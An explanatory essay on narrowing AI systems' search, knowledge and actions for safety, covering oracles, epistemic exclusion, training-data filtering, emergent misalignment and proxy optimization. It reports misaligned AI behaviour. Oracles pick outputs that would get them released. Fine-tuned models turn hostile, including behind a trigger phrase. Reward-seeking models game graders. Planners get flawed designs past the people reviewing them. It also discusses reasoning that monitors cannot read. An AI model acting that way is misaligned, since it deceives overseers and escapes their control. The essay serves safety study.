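Yudkowsky's principle of "domaining", from his 2022 list in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, is also an allowlist for knowledge, since the system should work out only what it needs to know for its task. His reason is that "cross-domain reasoning is where a lot of the threats come from".

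Restricting a search to one domain removes plans that depend on several, such as a chemical process that succeeds because it also manipulates the people who run it, but it leaves harmful plans that need only one. An AI restricted to chemistry can still propose a cheap solvent that poisons the factory's workers, so designers have to foresee the dangers inside each domain as well as decide where its borders lie. The principle also covers only "most" searches, so somebody must choose the exceptions.

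The same list describes a way to look for dangers without widening the search for plans. A separate component checks whether a finished plan has effects beyond its intended scope, and outputs only yes or no. Its analysis may be broader than the planner's, for example by looking a year ahead when the planner looks only a day ahead. Yudkowsky allows this because the planner never uses the answers to shape its plans.

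Dovetail, a research group, hopes to confine a search without making it weaker. Its *Domain-limited optimization* offers the hypothesis that people can safely build very powerful optimizers if each one optimizes only along a lower-dimensional part of the space of possible states. Making an AI of this kind more powerful would not widen the range of things it affects. Similarly, a heater controls the temperature of a room but not the arrangement of the furniture, and a stronger heater would change the temperature faster but still leave the furniture where it was.

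Dovetail compares this with electricity, which could do great damage outside its wires but reliably stays in them. The comparison gives some reason to think that a powerful system can be contained, but less reason to think that one that plans can be. Engineers know which materials conduct, whereas designers in a rich domain cannot list every way a permitted variable could affect the rest of the world. Even the heater could affect things outside its domain by scorching the furniture. Dovetail presents the idea as speculative and hopes that systems theory will supply a proper definition. Without one, designers cannot check whether a particular AI qualifies. Dovetail also notes that some systems may stay within a domain only temporarily, though perhaps for an extremely long time.

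### Answers that people can check in advance

Designers can make an AI's outputs few enough to check instead of restricting what it thinks about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume an oracle of unlimited intelligence that earns its highest reward by escaping. At least one of its possible outputs, $e$, would lead people to release it. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose from a list $L$ that does not contain $e$. In the extreme case, $L$ contains only "yes" and "no".

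This is opposition by Arbital's definitions, because the oracle would still choose $e$ if it could. The oracle would also fail the omnipotence test. But the designers can consider both words before they ask the question. Arbital's objection to opposition depends on a search too large for people to check, and Yudkowsky applies the test only to agents that act in the "rich real world". A list short enough to check completely is therefore a legitimate exception, as long as the oracle has no other way to affect the world.

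The list is no longer short when people combine answers. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, and use two oracles to choose among 1,024 possible answers. Each oracle picks from 32 messages, so together they can produce $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ pairs, and a pair may be dangerous even if both halves are safe. Four oracles can produce about a million combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore reward each answer separately, so that an oracle gains nothing from a scheme that takes several questions. They also advise people to verify and reward one answer before asking for the next.

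Giving an answer on the list can also make it true. Suppose a company would earn a profit of 6 if the oracle said nothing, but a published forecast influences investors and customers, so that the actual profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 would be wrong, because it would lead to a profit of 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would choose 10.5, because that forecast leads to a profit of exactly 10.5. Similarly, a forecast that a bank will fail might start the panic that makes it fail. The designers therefore have to foresee what people will do with each answer, even a one-word answer.

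Armstrong and O'Rourke have a second design that deals with this by changing the reward. A *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only in the rare cases when the system hides its answer from everyone and scores it automatically later. If $I_E$ is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ measures how well the answer $o$ matches the quantity $F$. Persuading a reader earns nothing, because no answer that people read is ever rewarded. In an experiment with 26 fictional companies, a small network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when nobody saw the forecasts, but not when people did. It would say 6 in the example above, and the company would earn 7.8. The design allows long answers, but the designers have to make sure that the automatic scoring is safe from manipulation.

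### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of an oracle with nothing to gain from its answers. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI has no goals, and its only output is an estimate of how probable a statement is. This is almost the reverse of a domain limit, since the system keeps its broad knowledge and may need to understand deception in detail, but should have no reason to deceive.

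*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the plan more exact, starting with the training data. If a company says that its product is safe, the data record that the company said so, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question. The aim is for the system, called the Predictor, to explain what people say and want without adopting their claims and goals.

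Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no training signal depends on what the Predictor's answers bring about after release. If a forecast causes a bank to fail, the Predictor gets no reward for the forecast coming true. Developers may not even choose between versions of the Predictor by comparing their accuracy after release. This prevents answers from being selected for their effects, though the Predictor can still estimate those effects if asked.

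Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by no more than 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the proof does not supply real ones.

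The argument for a small share is that a harmful scheme would need many coordinated errors. If it needed 20 independent mistakes, each with a 1% chance, the probability would be $10^{-40}$. But if one hidden flaw caused all 20, the probability could be close to 1%. The argument depends on such flaws being rare and on training not favouring them. It concerns harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause. The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or honest mistakes due to a lack of data.

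People can also build agents around the Predictor. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carry out the answers. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, deliberately include an agent in the design. An external program, the scaffold, receives a goal and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and other software compares the estimates with fixed limits. The scaffold now does the searching for plans, and the designers still have to foresee which harms to ask about and decide how much risk to accept.

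When the Predictor's estimates rule out a plan, the surrounding software may request a revised one from the scaffold. If the Predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a scaffold that submits 1,000 harmful revisions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The scaffold would then be searching for plans whose harm the Predictor misses, even though nobody gave it that goal. Yudkowsky's rule that safety answers never shape the plans would prevent this. A scaffold could come close to that rule by stopping at the first rejection and calling a person, but it would then lose some good plans that needed only a small correction.

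## Can reasoning be kept inside one domain?

The third premise in the argument for narrowing is that designers can build a search that stays inside the smaller space. This is hardest when the limit is a domain, because designers have to keep an AI from drawing on other subjects that would help it, and facts about one subject usually carry information about others.

### The basement and the number 333

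An *epistemic exclusion* is a limit that stops an AI from modeling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or lets it use only models too simple to be as accurate as possible. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how anyone would build an AI that predicts the rest of the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. He expected many simple attempts to fail because the AI, to make its other predictions more accurate, would build something that did the job of a basement model without technically being one.

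Suppose an AI has to predict household electricity bills, and half of all houses have a freezer in the basement that adds $10 a month. If the AI ignores basements and predicts the average, it will be wrong by $5 for every house. It can do better by storing how far each address's bill was from the average last month. That number is +5 for houses with a freezer and −5 for the rest, so it encodes what is in the basement even though it isn't labelled that way. Deleting every variable labelled "basement" would therefore not remove it. The designers could instead delete every variable that correlates with what is in the basement, but this would make the bills harder to predict, and they would have to look in some basements to find the correlation.

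Yudkowsky's other example is a very good mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so anyone who knows the usual test for divisibility by nine can see that it isn't. The mathematician would have to forget the test or refuse to apply it to this one number, and would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. Someone who knew that there are 67 primes below 337, and had found all 67 without testing 333, could also conclude that 333 isn't prime. Blocking these routes one at a time would have the usual weakness of a blocklist, which is that it misses any route nobody thought to list.

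Yudkowsky's reply to his own puzzle is that people who want an exclusion have a reason for it, and the reason determines how much leakage they can tolerate. For the behaviorist genie, one reason is to stop the AI from manipulating its programmers. With a crude model of people, the AI may be able to infer that operators sleep at night but not which sentence would persuade a particular operator to do something. The designers can also accept somewhat worse predictions about everything else. They then have to measure how much the AI can infer about the excluded subject and judge what harm it could do with that knowledge, which is difficult but not paradoxical. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that an AI would itself want to keep.

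### Is there a part to switch off?

The objection that a general AI has no separate module for each subject rests on Arbital's point that particular abilities often come from more general ones. For example, weakening an AI's grasp of how metal bends or how air flows would affect its designs for both cars and planes. As a warning, Arbital cites the popular idea of limiting an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion". A planner that scores options and picks the highest-scoring one may have no such part to remove, so designers need a good picture of an AI's internal processes before they can tell which limits are easy to impose.

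A second obstacle, according to Arbital, is that greater ability is useful for almost any task, so an AI will tend to have reasons to regain an ability its designers took away. The designers would have to remove those reasons everywhere they arise.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a much stronger position, that nobody can securely weaken a general AI in one domain without ruining it altogether. It attributes this view to Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Nate Soares and John Wentworth, and says that Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies do not share it. If the attribution is right, Yudkowsky, who wrote most of the case for narrowing, doubts that anyone can make a domain limit secure. This fits his treatment of domaining as one safeguard among several.

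Testing an exclusion raises a further problem. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI in its early stages that has such a safeguard but may read human science fiction, which covers many of the things designers might want it not to consider, including manipulative machines and distant superintelligences. The designers could stop the AI from reading this fiction, but the post argues that an AI restricted this way would be a poor model for methods that have to work more generally.

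### Circuits that used more than their wiring

The leaks described so far have involved an AI that infers things. Two experiments with evolved electronics showed that physical leaks can happen without any inference.

Engineers usually think of a digital chip as cells that pass ones and zeros along wires. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without the clock that normally keeps the parts of a chip in step. A computer loaded each candidate, described by a string of 1,800 bits, onto the real chip to score it.

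After several thousand generations, the search produced a circuit that did the task. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. These cells were probably affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked less well on a different part of the same chip, so it evidently depended on physical peculiarities of the cells it had evolved on.

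Thompson left out the clock on purpose to see what evolution would do without the usual rules of digital design. He therefore expected the search to use the chip's physics somehow, but the particular effects it found were surprising.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe evolving circuits of transistors to work as oscillators, which generate a regular electrical wave. Some of the successful circuits unexpectedly generated no wave themselves. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Such a circuit would fail in a room without the computers.

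Every candidate in both experiments was a permitted setting of the switches, so the action limit held. The designers were wrong only about what those settings could do. A limit on knowledge would not have helped either, because the search programs had no information about radio or electromagnetism. They tried circuits and kept the ones that scored well. A search that tests its options on the real world can exploit an effect it cannot represent, so a domain limit has to cover how options are scored as well as the information available to the planner.

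One way to keep a search inside one domain is to score options in a simulation that leaves out the excluded subject. If the simulation has no radio waves, the search won't favour a circuit for working as an aerial, although it could still produce one by accident. The simulation will have its own flaws, like the one that let the carrier-landing software record an enormous force as zero. Another remedy is to vary the tests, as Thompson did in later work by scoring each circuit on several chips at different temperatures. This penalized circuits that relied on the quirks of one chip.

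### Inferring a fact that nobody stated

Developers can delete information from a language model's training data to keep the model from learning it, but the remaining documents may still imply it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models pick up such implications. They called Paris "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on statements about the distance and direction from City 50337 to known cities. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, using other numbers. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no statement named the hidden city.

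Three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on the globe, so the statements together contained the answer, though none did alone. When the researchers asked which city a number stood for, the trained models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning and without the training statements in the prompt. When asked to pick a common food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they put 57% of the probability on the correct one, so they had combined the inferred fact with other knowledge.

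Another task spread the evidence much more thinly. The models saw the results of individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single document could reveal much. The models' answers were not very accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin gave 80% a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was consistent enough to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by which coin they were trained on.

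Treutlein and colleagues stressed that this ability was unreliable, especially for more complicated facts, and thought that the models of the time were unlikely to use it in situations that mattered for safety. That assessment was about models that developers have long since replaced. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

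### Filtering a subject out of the training data

A small set of related facts may be easier to withhold than a single fact, because filtering the training data can also remove most of the documents that imply them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with areas of biology that bear on biological weapons. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

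The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. On the standard four-choice test of this knowledge, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

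Filtering was also hard to undo. The researchers trained the models for another 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the filtered models still learned it less readily than the others. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on forbidden topics, and training the model on general encyclopedia text was enough to undo it. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run far more than 10,000, so O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be finding good training material.

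The protection from filtering largely disappeared when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied with each one the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other, but further training combined with supplied text defeated every defence the researchers tried.

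A model that never trained on a subject can still read about it if it has a search tool, so limiting what a planner knows also requires limiting what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this weakness could be useful when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company could connect the model to a database on the excluded subject for trusted users only. This is similar to a planner that needs permission to search outside its domain, except that permission depends on who the user is.

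The researchers tried to strengthen the exclusion by training the filtered models on false documents about the excluded subject, expecting wrong beliefs to be even harder to correct than ignorance. This often had the opposite effect and raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess, even though its facts were wrong.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes a method that isolates dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, in particular modules of a language model. Developers can then switch these modules on or off, so they may not have to choose between a model with the knowledge and one without it. This weakens the objection that a general system has no separate modules, at least for factual knowledge, because developers can create some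 on purpose. They still have to decide in advance what belongs in each module, and the rest of the model might infer some of that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small share of documents. They do not expect it to work for tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model needs no special knowledge to show them.

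### Behaviour that spreads from one subject to others

Training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and does not tell the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humanity. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open questions were harmful or hostile, compared with none of the original model's.

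The subject matter alone did not cause this. When the researchers changed the training requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the answers contained the same code, but the model's behaviour elsewhere stayed normal. In another version, the model was trained to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request, and its hostility to people then appeared only with that phrase. Training can therefore confine a behaviour to one context, but here the context was defined by a phrase in the prompt, and when the phrase was present the behaviour was not limited to any subject.

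In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. They succeeded only by adding a penalty on KL divergence from the original model's answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards general misbehaviour. The generally misbehaving model also fitted the medical data better for a given amount of change to the network, which helps explain why ordinary training reaches it first.

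Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an easier way to get the narrow version. They varied the learning schedule, hoping that training would settle on a different solution, but found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned in general. However, a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Developers might be able to use this to predict where a behaviour will spread before they train it in.

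Selection during training offers one explanation for how unrelated traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Let $z$ be how strongly an answer shows some trait and $w$ how much training favours that answer. If the trait score of each answer stays fixed, the average changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

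Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and training keeps only those. If 30% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones sound boastful, the share of boastful answers rises from 25% to 30%, although nobody rewarded boasting. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked patterns in its internal activity over 20 steps of reinforcement learning. Whether a pattern became more or less common was associated with its initial correlation with reward, but the size of the change varied. If a trait that spreads this way is not specific to mathematics, it will also appear in other subjects.

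### Varied training and general strategies

The examples above used training data on a single subject, but developers train general systems on many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task.

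A simple calculation shows how training on varied tasks could favor reward-seeking. Suppose that each kind of task has its own trick, and that every trick starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. Each round of training on a task multiplies both that task's trick and reward-seeking by 1.1, and there are 100 rounds. With one kind of task, both grow equally, so the trick stays 1,000 times as common. With ten kinds of task and ten rounds on each, every trick grows by a factor of about 2.6, while reward-seeking grows in every round, by a factor of about 13,800 in total, so reward-seeking ends up about five times as common as any one trick.

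*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a more developed toy model. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. The variety needed rises roughly as a power of that initial rarity. The post presents this as a hypothesis about real training.

Training is a search, so these results give a reason to narrow it. A system trained on a few similar tasks should be less likely to learn a strategy for pleasing graders in general. But Betley and colleagues trained a model on one kind of task, and it still learned behaviour that extended beyond that task. In the calculation, training can favour a general strategy even with a single task if that strategy starts out common enough, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues' findings suggest that general misbehaviour was easy for their models to reach. Variety can also be useful when people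 want the general strategy, as Thompson's tests on several chips illustrate.

Developers also run into the opposite problem, getting a narrow effect when they want a broad one. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

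In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on fictional dilemmas like the ones in a test of misbehaviour. The models did better on the test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas generalised much further and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice resembles the test less than the fictional dilemmas do.

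The advice training is a counterexample to the idea that bad behaviour spreads and good behaviour doesn't. Across these cases, the subject of the training data is a poor guide to how far its effects will reach. Whether the effects of training on insecure code spread depended on why the user had asked for the code. If a developer defines a domain by subject, the effects of training may therefore extend beyond it.

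### What developers can enforce today

Action limits are the easiest of the three to enforce, because ordinary software outside the model can check every command and refuse any that are not permitted. This works whatever the model knows or intends, as long as people configure the software correctly. They failed to do so in security exercises where Claude models had an open Internet connection. But even a permitted command can have effects far beyond what the designers had in mind, as the permitted settings in Bird and Layzell's circuits did.

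Developers can count tokens, attempts and computing time exactly, but it is harder for them to know how much searching a given budget allows. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a cap on written reasoning will restrict it less. A cap on total computing also covers unwritten reasoning, but developers would have to tighten it as models learn to do more with the same amount.

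Limiting a model's reasoning to one domain is the weakest way to narrow its search. Filtering training data can withhold precise facts from a model that has no way to look them up, and O'Brien and colleagues' results are good evidence for this in fairly small models. Getting a model to plan without using a subject it already knows is a different task, and people cannot easily verify that it has worked. They can read the model's written reasoning, but this reveals less when the model leaves more of its reasoning unwritten. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

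Yudkowsky most wanted to exclude information about what people believe, want and find persuasive, which is among the hardest subjects to filter because it appears in almost everything people write. Developers can delete specialist biology and keep a useful model, since it appears in only a small share of documents. A language model trained without information about people's beliefs and wants would have very little left to learn from, so a behaviorist genie would need a different kind of training data or a reliable way to keep its planner from using what it knows about people.

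## Risks from what a narrow system does not know

An AI that knew too little about people to manipulate them might also know too little to see that a plan would hurt them. Such ignorance could make the fifth premise of the argument for narrowing false, since that premise says a restriction does not raise risk in some other way.

### Harm that raises the score and harm that does not

A harm is *selected* if the plan would score lower without it, and *accidental* if the plan would score just as well. An AI that deceives its operators so that they leave it running does selected harm, because operators who knew the truth would stop the plan. A chemistry AI that chooses a cheap solvent that poisons factory workers does accidental harm, because a harmless solvent at the same price would have scored the same.

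Deceiving a particular operator takes detailed information about that person, so a domain limit that excludes this information makes the search unlikely to find a plan that works. But an AI can choose a poisonous solvent without knowing any toxicology. If designers exclude toxicology, the poisonous solvents stay in the option space and the AI can no longer recognize them.

Suppose ten solvents would do the job and three are poisonous. An AI that looks only at price will pick a poisonous one 30% of the time if price is unrelated to toxicity, and every time if the three poisonous ones are the cheapest. An AI that knows toxicology can avoid all three, as long as its designers tell it to avoid poisons or ask it what could go wrong.

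### The search for a safe refrigerant

Early household refrigerators used gases such as methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, wanted a replacement. He recalled in the radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime* that under the "ideal specifications" the new gas must not burn, poison or irritate, and should not be expensive. EBSCO's account dates his request to early 1930, while others put it in 1928.

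The chemists Thomas Midgley and Albert Henne made compounds of carbon, fluorine and other elements and tested each one's boiling point, flammability and toxicity. According to Invention & Technology, Midgley was surprised that fluorine looked promising, because many of its compounds are poisonous, but its bond with carbon seemed particularly stable. Dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon, passed the tests. It became the first of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a widely used family of compounds.

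In 1974, Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, reported that these gases might last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone:

$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}.$$

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many molecules of ozone.

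The damage was accidental, because an otherwise identical gas that did not harm the ozone layer would have met the specifications equally well. But the specifications indirectly made the damage more likely, because the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere.

To identify the danger, a broader search would have needed information that the gas would last for decades, reach the stratosphere and break up in the light there, and that the chlorine would destroy ozone. Chemists in 1930 could have guessed from the gas's stability that it would last for decades, but they did not know the whole chain. Rowland (1987) described the 1974 paper as the first detailed report on what happens to these gases after release. Even in 1973, the scientist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard"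 (Lawrence Hall of Science, *A Mystery Solved*).

That same year, as he recalled in *Atmospheric Chemistry*, Rowland proposed to find out what eventually happens to a gas that hardly reacts with anything. Midgley's team could have asked the same question in 1930 and treated the lack of an answer as a reason for caution. So a broader search might have helped by revealing a gap in knowledge, even though it could not have filled it.

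The chemists did not choose to be ignorant, but a domain limit would deliberately keep existing knowledge from an AI. Designers today know about the ozone layer, so they could add it to the specifications. The danger is in harms that they would not think to list but that an AI with wider knowledge could have pointed out. Yudkowsky's list of design principles includes one remedy, a separate checker that may look more widely than the planner does.

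### Scores that leave out things people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of what happens when a score omits things that people value. A state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes. The true value $V$ rises with every attribute, but the score $U$ covers only $J < L$ of them and rises with each of those. Total resource use also rises with every attribute and must stay within a fixed limit. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

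They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on one that counts, so it would not have settled.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, that the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, and that the system's score counts only the first two. The system might begin by using up spare resources, which raises the first two to about 3.7 each and the total from 18 to about 19.5. After that, it can improve its score only by reducing diversity and well-being. It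 ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of about 14.1.

By the definition above, this harm is selected, because the score would be lower if diversity and well-being kept their share of the resources. A search can select such a harm even if the system represents neither diversity nor well-being, so a domain limit gives no protection against harm of this kind.

Under a second theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, for any level of true value, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

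In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth disputes both conditions. He points out that an attribute may reach its lowest value before the loss outweighs the gain, in which case people end up better off. The compactness condition also excludes every measure of value that has a lower bound, although a search can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, that some omitted attribute is initially above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the initial state. When this condition holds, maximizing the score eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. The example meets the condition because the total cannot exceed 17.3 when diversity is 0, which is below the initial 18. Neither version of the result shows how soon the harm arrives.

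An effort limit could help here by stopping the system near 19.5. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting optimization. That paper's first remedy is to have the system hold the omitted attributes constant, which would also stop it at 19.5. But the system or somebody else has to track diversity to hold it constant, and a domain limit could prevent the system from tracking it.

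Their other remedy is for people to revise the score regularly. Neth objects that their version requires people to measure the attributes they left out of the score because those were hard to measure. He suggests a less demanding rule of stopping whenever things start getting worse. This would have worked badly for CFCs, because decades passed before anyone recognized the harm. Even after releases stop, a gas can stay in the air for a long time. If it lasts 100 years on average, 61% of it is still there 50 years after the last release.

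### An AI that does not model people

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, which is allowed to use only approved and fairly crude models of minds, is the most developed proposal for excluding a domain. The exclusion is meant to prevent manipulation, but Arbital lists other problems it might also prevent. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious and suffer, which Arbital calls mindcrime. If an AI models distant superintelligences, its guesses about them might influence what it does. An AI that understands minds, including its own, could more easily improve itself.

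The exclusion rules out many of the obvious ways to teach an AI what its users want, and somebody has to enforce it. In one version, people approve each new subject before the AI may think about it. If the AI tried to open one new subject a second, they would have to check 86,400 requests a day.

A commenter on the page doubted that the exclusion would make the problem much easier. The commenter argued that if an AI is safe until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

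*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason for excluding human models that applies even to an AI with no hostile aims. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system, and people review the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what people approve of, its design may look good because it suits the reviewers, which makes their review a less independent check.

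Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the AI's designs are good, and that all of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones pass review. Then 69% of the designs that pass are good. If modelling the reviewers lets the AI get half of its bad designs past them, that figure drops to 18%. Modelling people could also improve the designs, but it would have to raise the share of good ones from 10% to 53% for a pass to be as reliable as before.

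Leaving models of people out of an AI does not make reviews of its designs fully independent. If people keep rejecting designs and adjusting the AI, they will eventually arrive at a version that passes, perhaps because they miss its flaws. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this process to select for missed flaws less strongly than an AI that models its reviewers while it plans.

Ordinary programming errors are another concern. If a mistake reverses the sign of an AI's goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would work against those preferences. The worst outcomes depend on information about people, so an AI without it is less likely to produce them. Even an AI that represents people's values correctly could attract threats from others who hope to control it by endangering what it cares about.

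Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider these arguments decisive. Someone would have to turn each useful task into one that the AI can do without understanding people, and it is unclear how. For example, a transit system is for people, so even the description of the task contains information about what they need. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many tasks.

### Less manipulation, but less oversight

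Scott Garrabrant returned to the question in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, and by then his main reason had changed. He thought people might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about humans at all, but he was much less hopeful that they could tell whether an AI thinking about humans is helping or manipulating them. A rule excluding every model of people would therefore be easier for overseers to check.

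But excluding knowledge of people also makes it harder to oversee how an AI reasons. People can give an AI feedback on its reasoning steps as well as its results, but feedback on the steps teaches it how people reason and what they approve of. An AI that had to stay ignorant of people would therefore learn to reason mainly through feedback on its results, and might reason in ways that nobody can follow. Garrabrant considered this a real risk, and was unsure whether it was larger or smaller than the risk from an AI that models people.

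Shah thought that a system which knew only science might be safer if it were somewhat smarter than people, because it could not plan a successful betrayal of people without understanding them. He feared it more at much higher levels of ability. If such a system wanted more resources, it would have a reason to study the outside world and could learn about people quickly, so its ignorance might stop protecting people when they most needed that protection.

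They also disagreed about how useful systems that don't model people could be. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that such a system can do valuable science. Shah doubted that a system could learn general scientific reasoning without learning from people, and thought that plans based on human oversight were far more likely to work. Garrabrant thought that systems without models of people had only a small chance of doing enough to make the future safe, but that this chance justified some research.

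### Whether a small task requires knowing what people value

Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that even a simple request depends on many values. He imagined an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that makes a specified outcome happen. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets it to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

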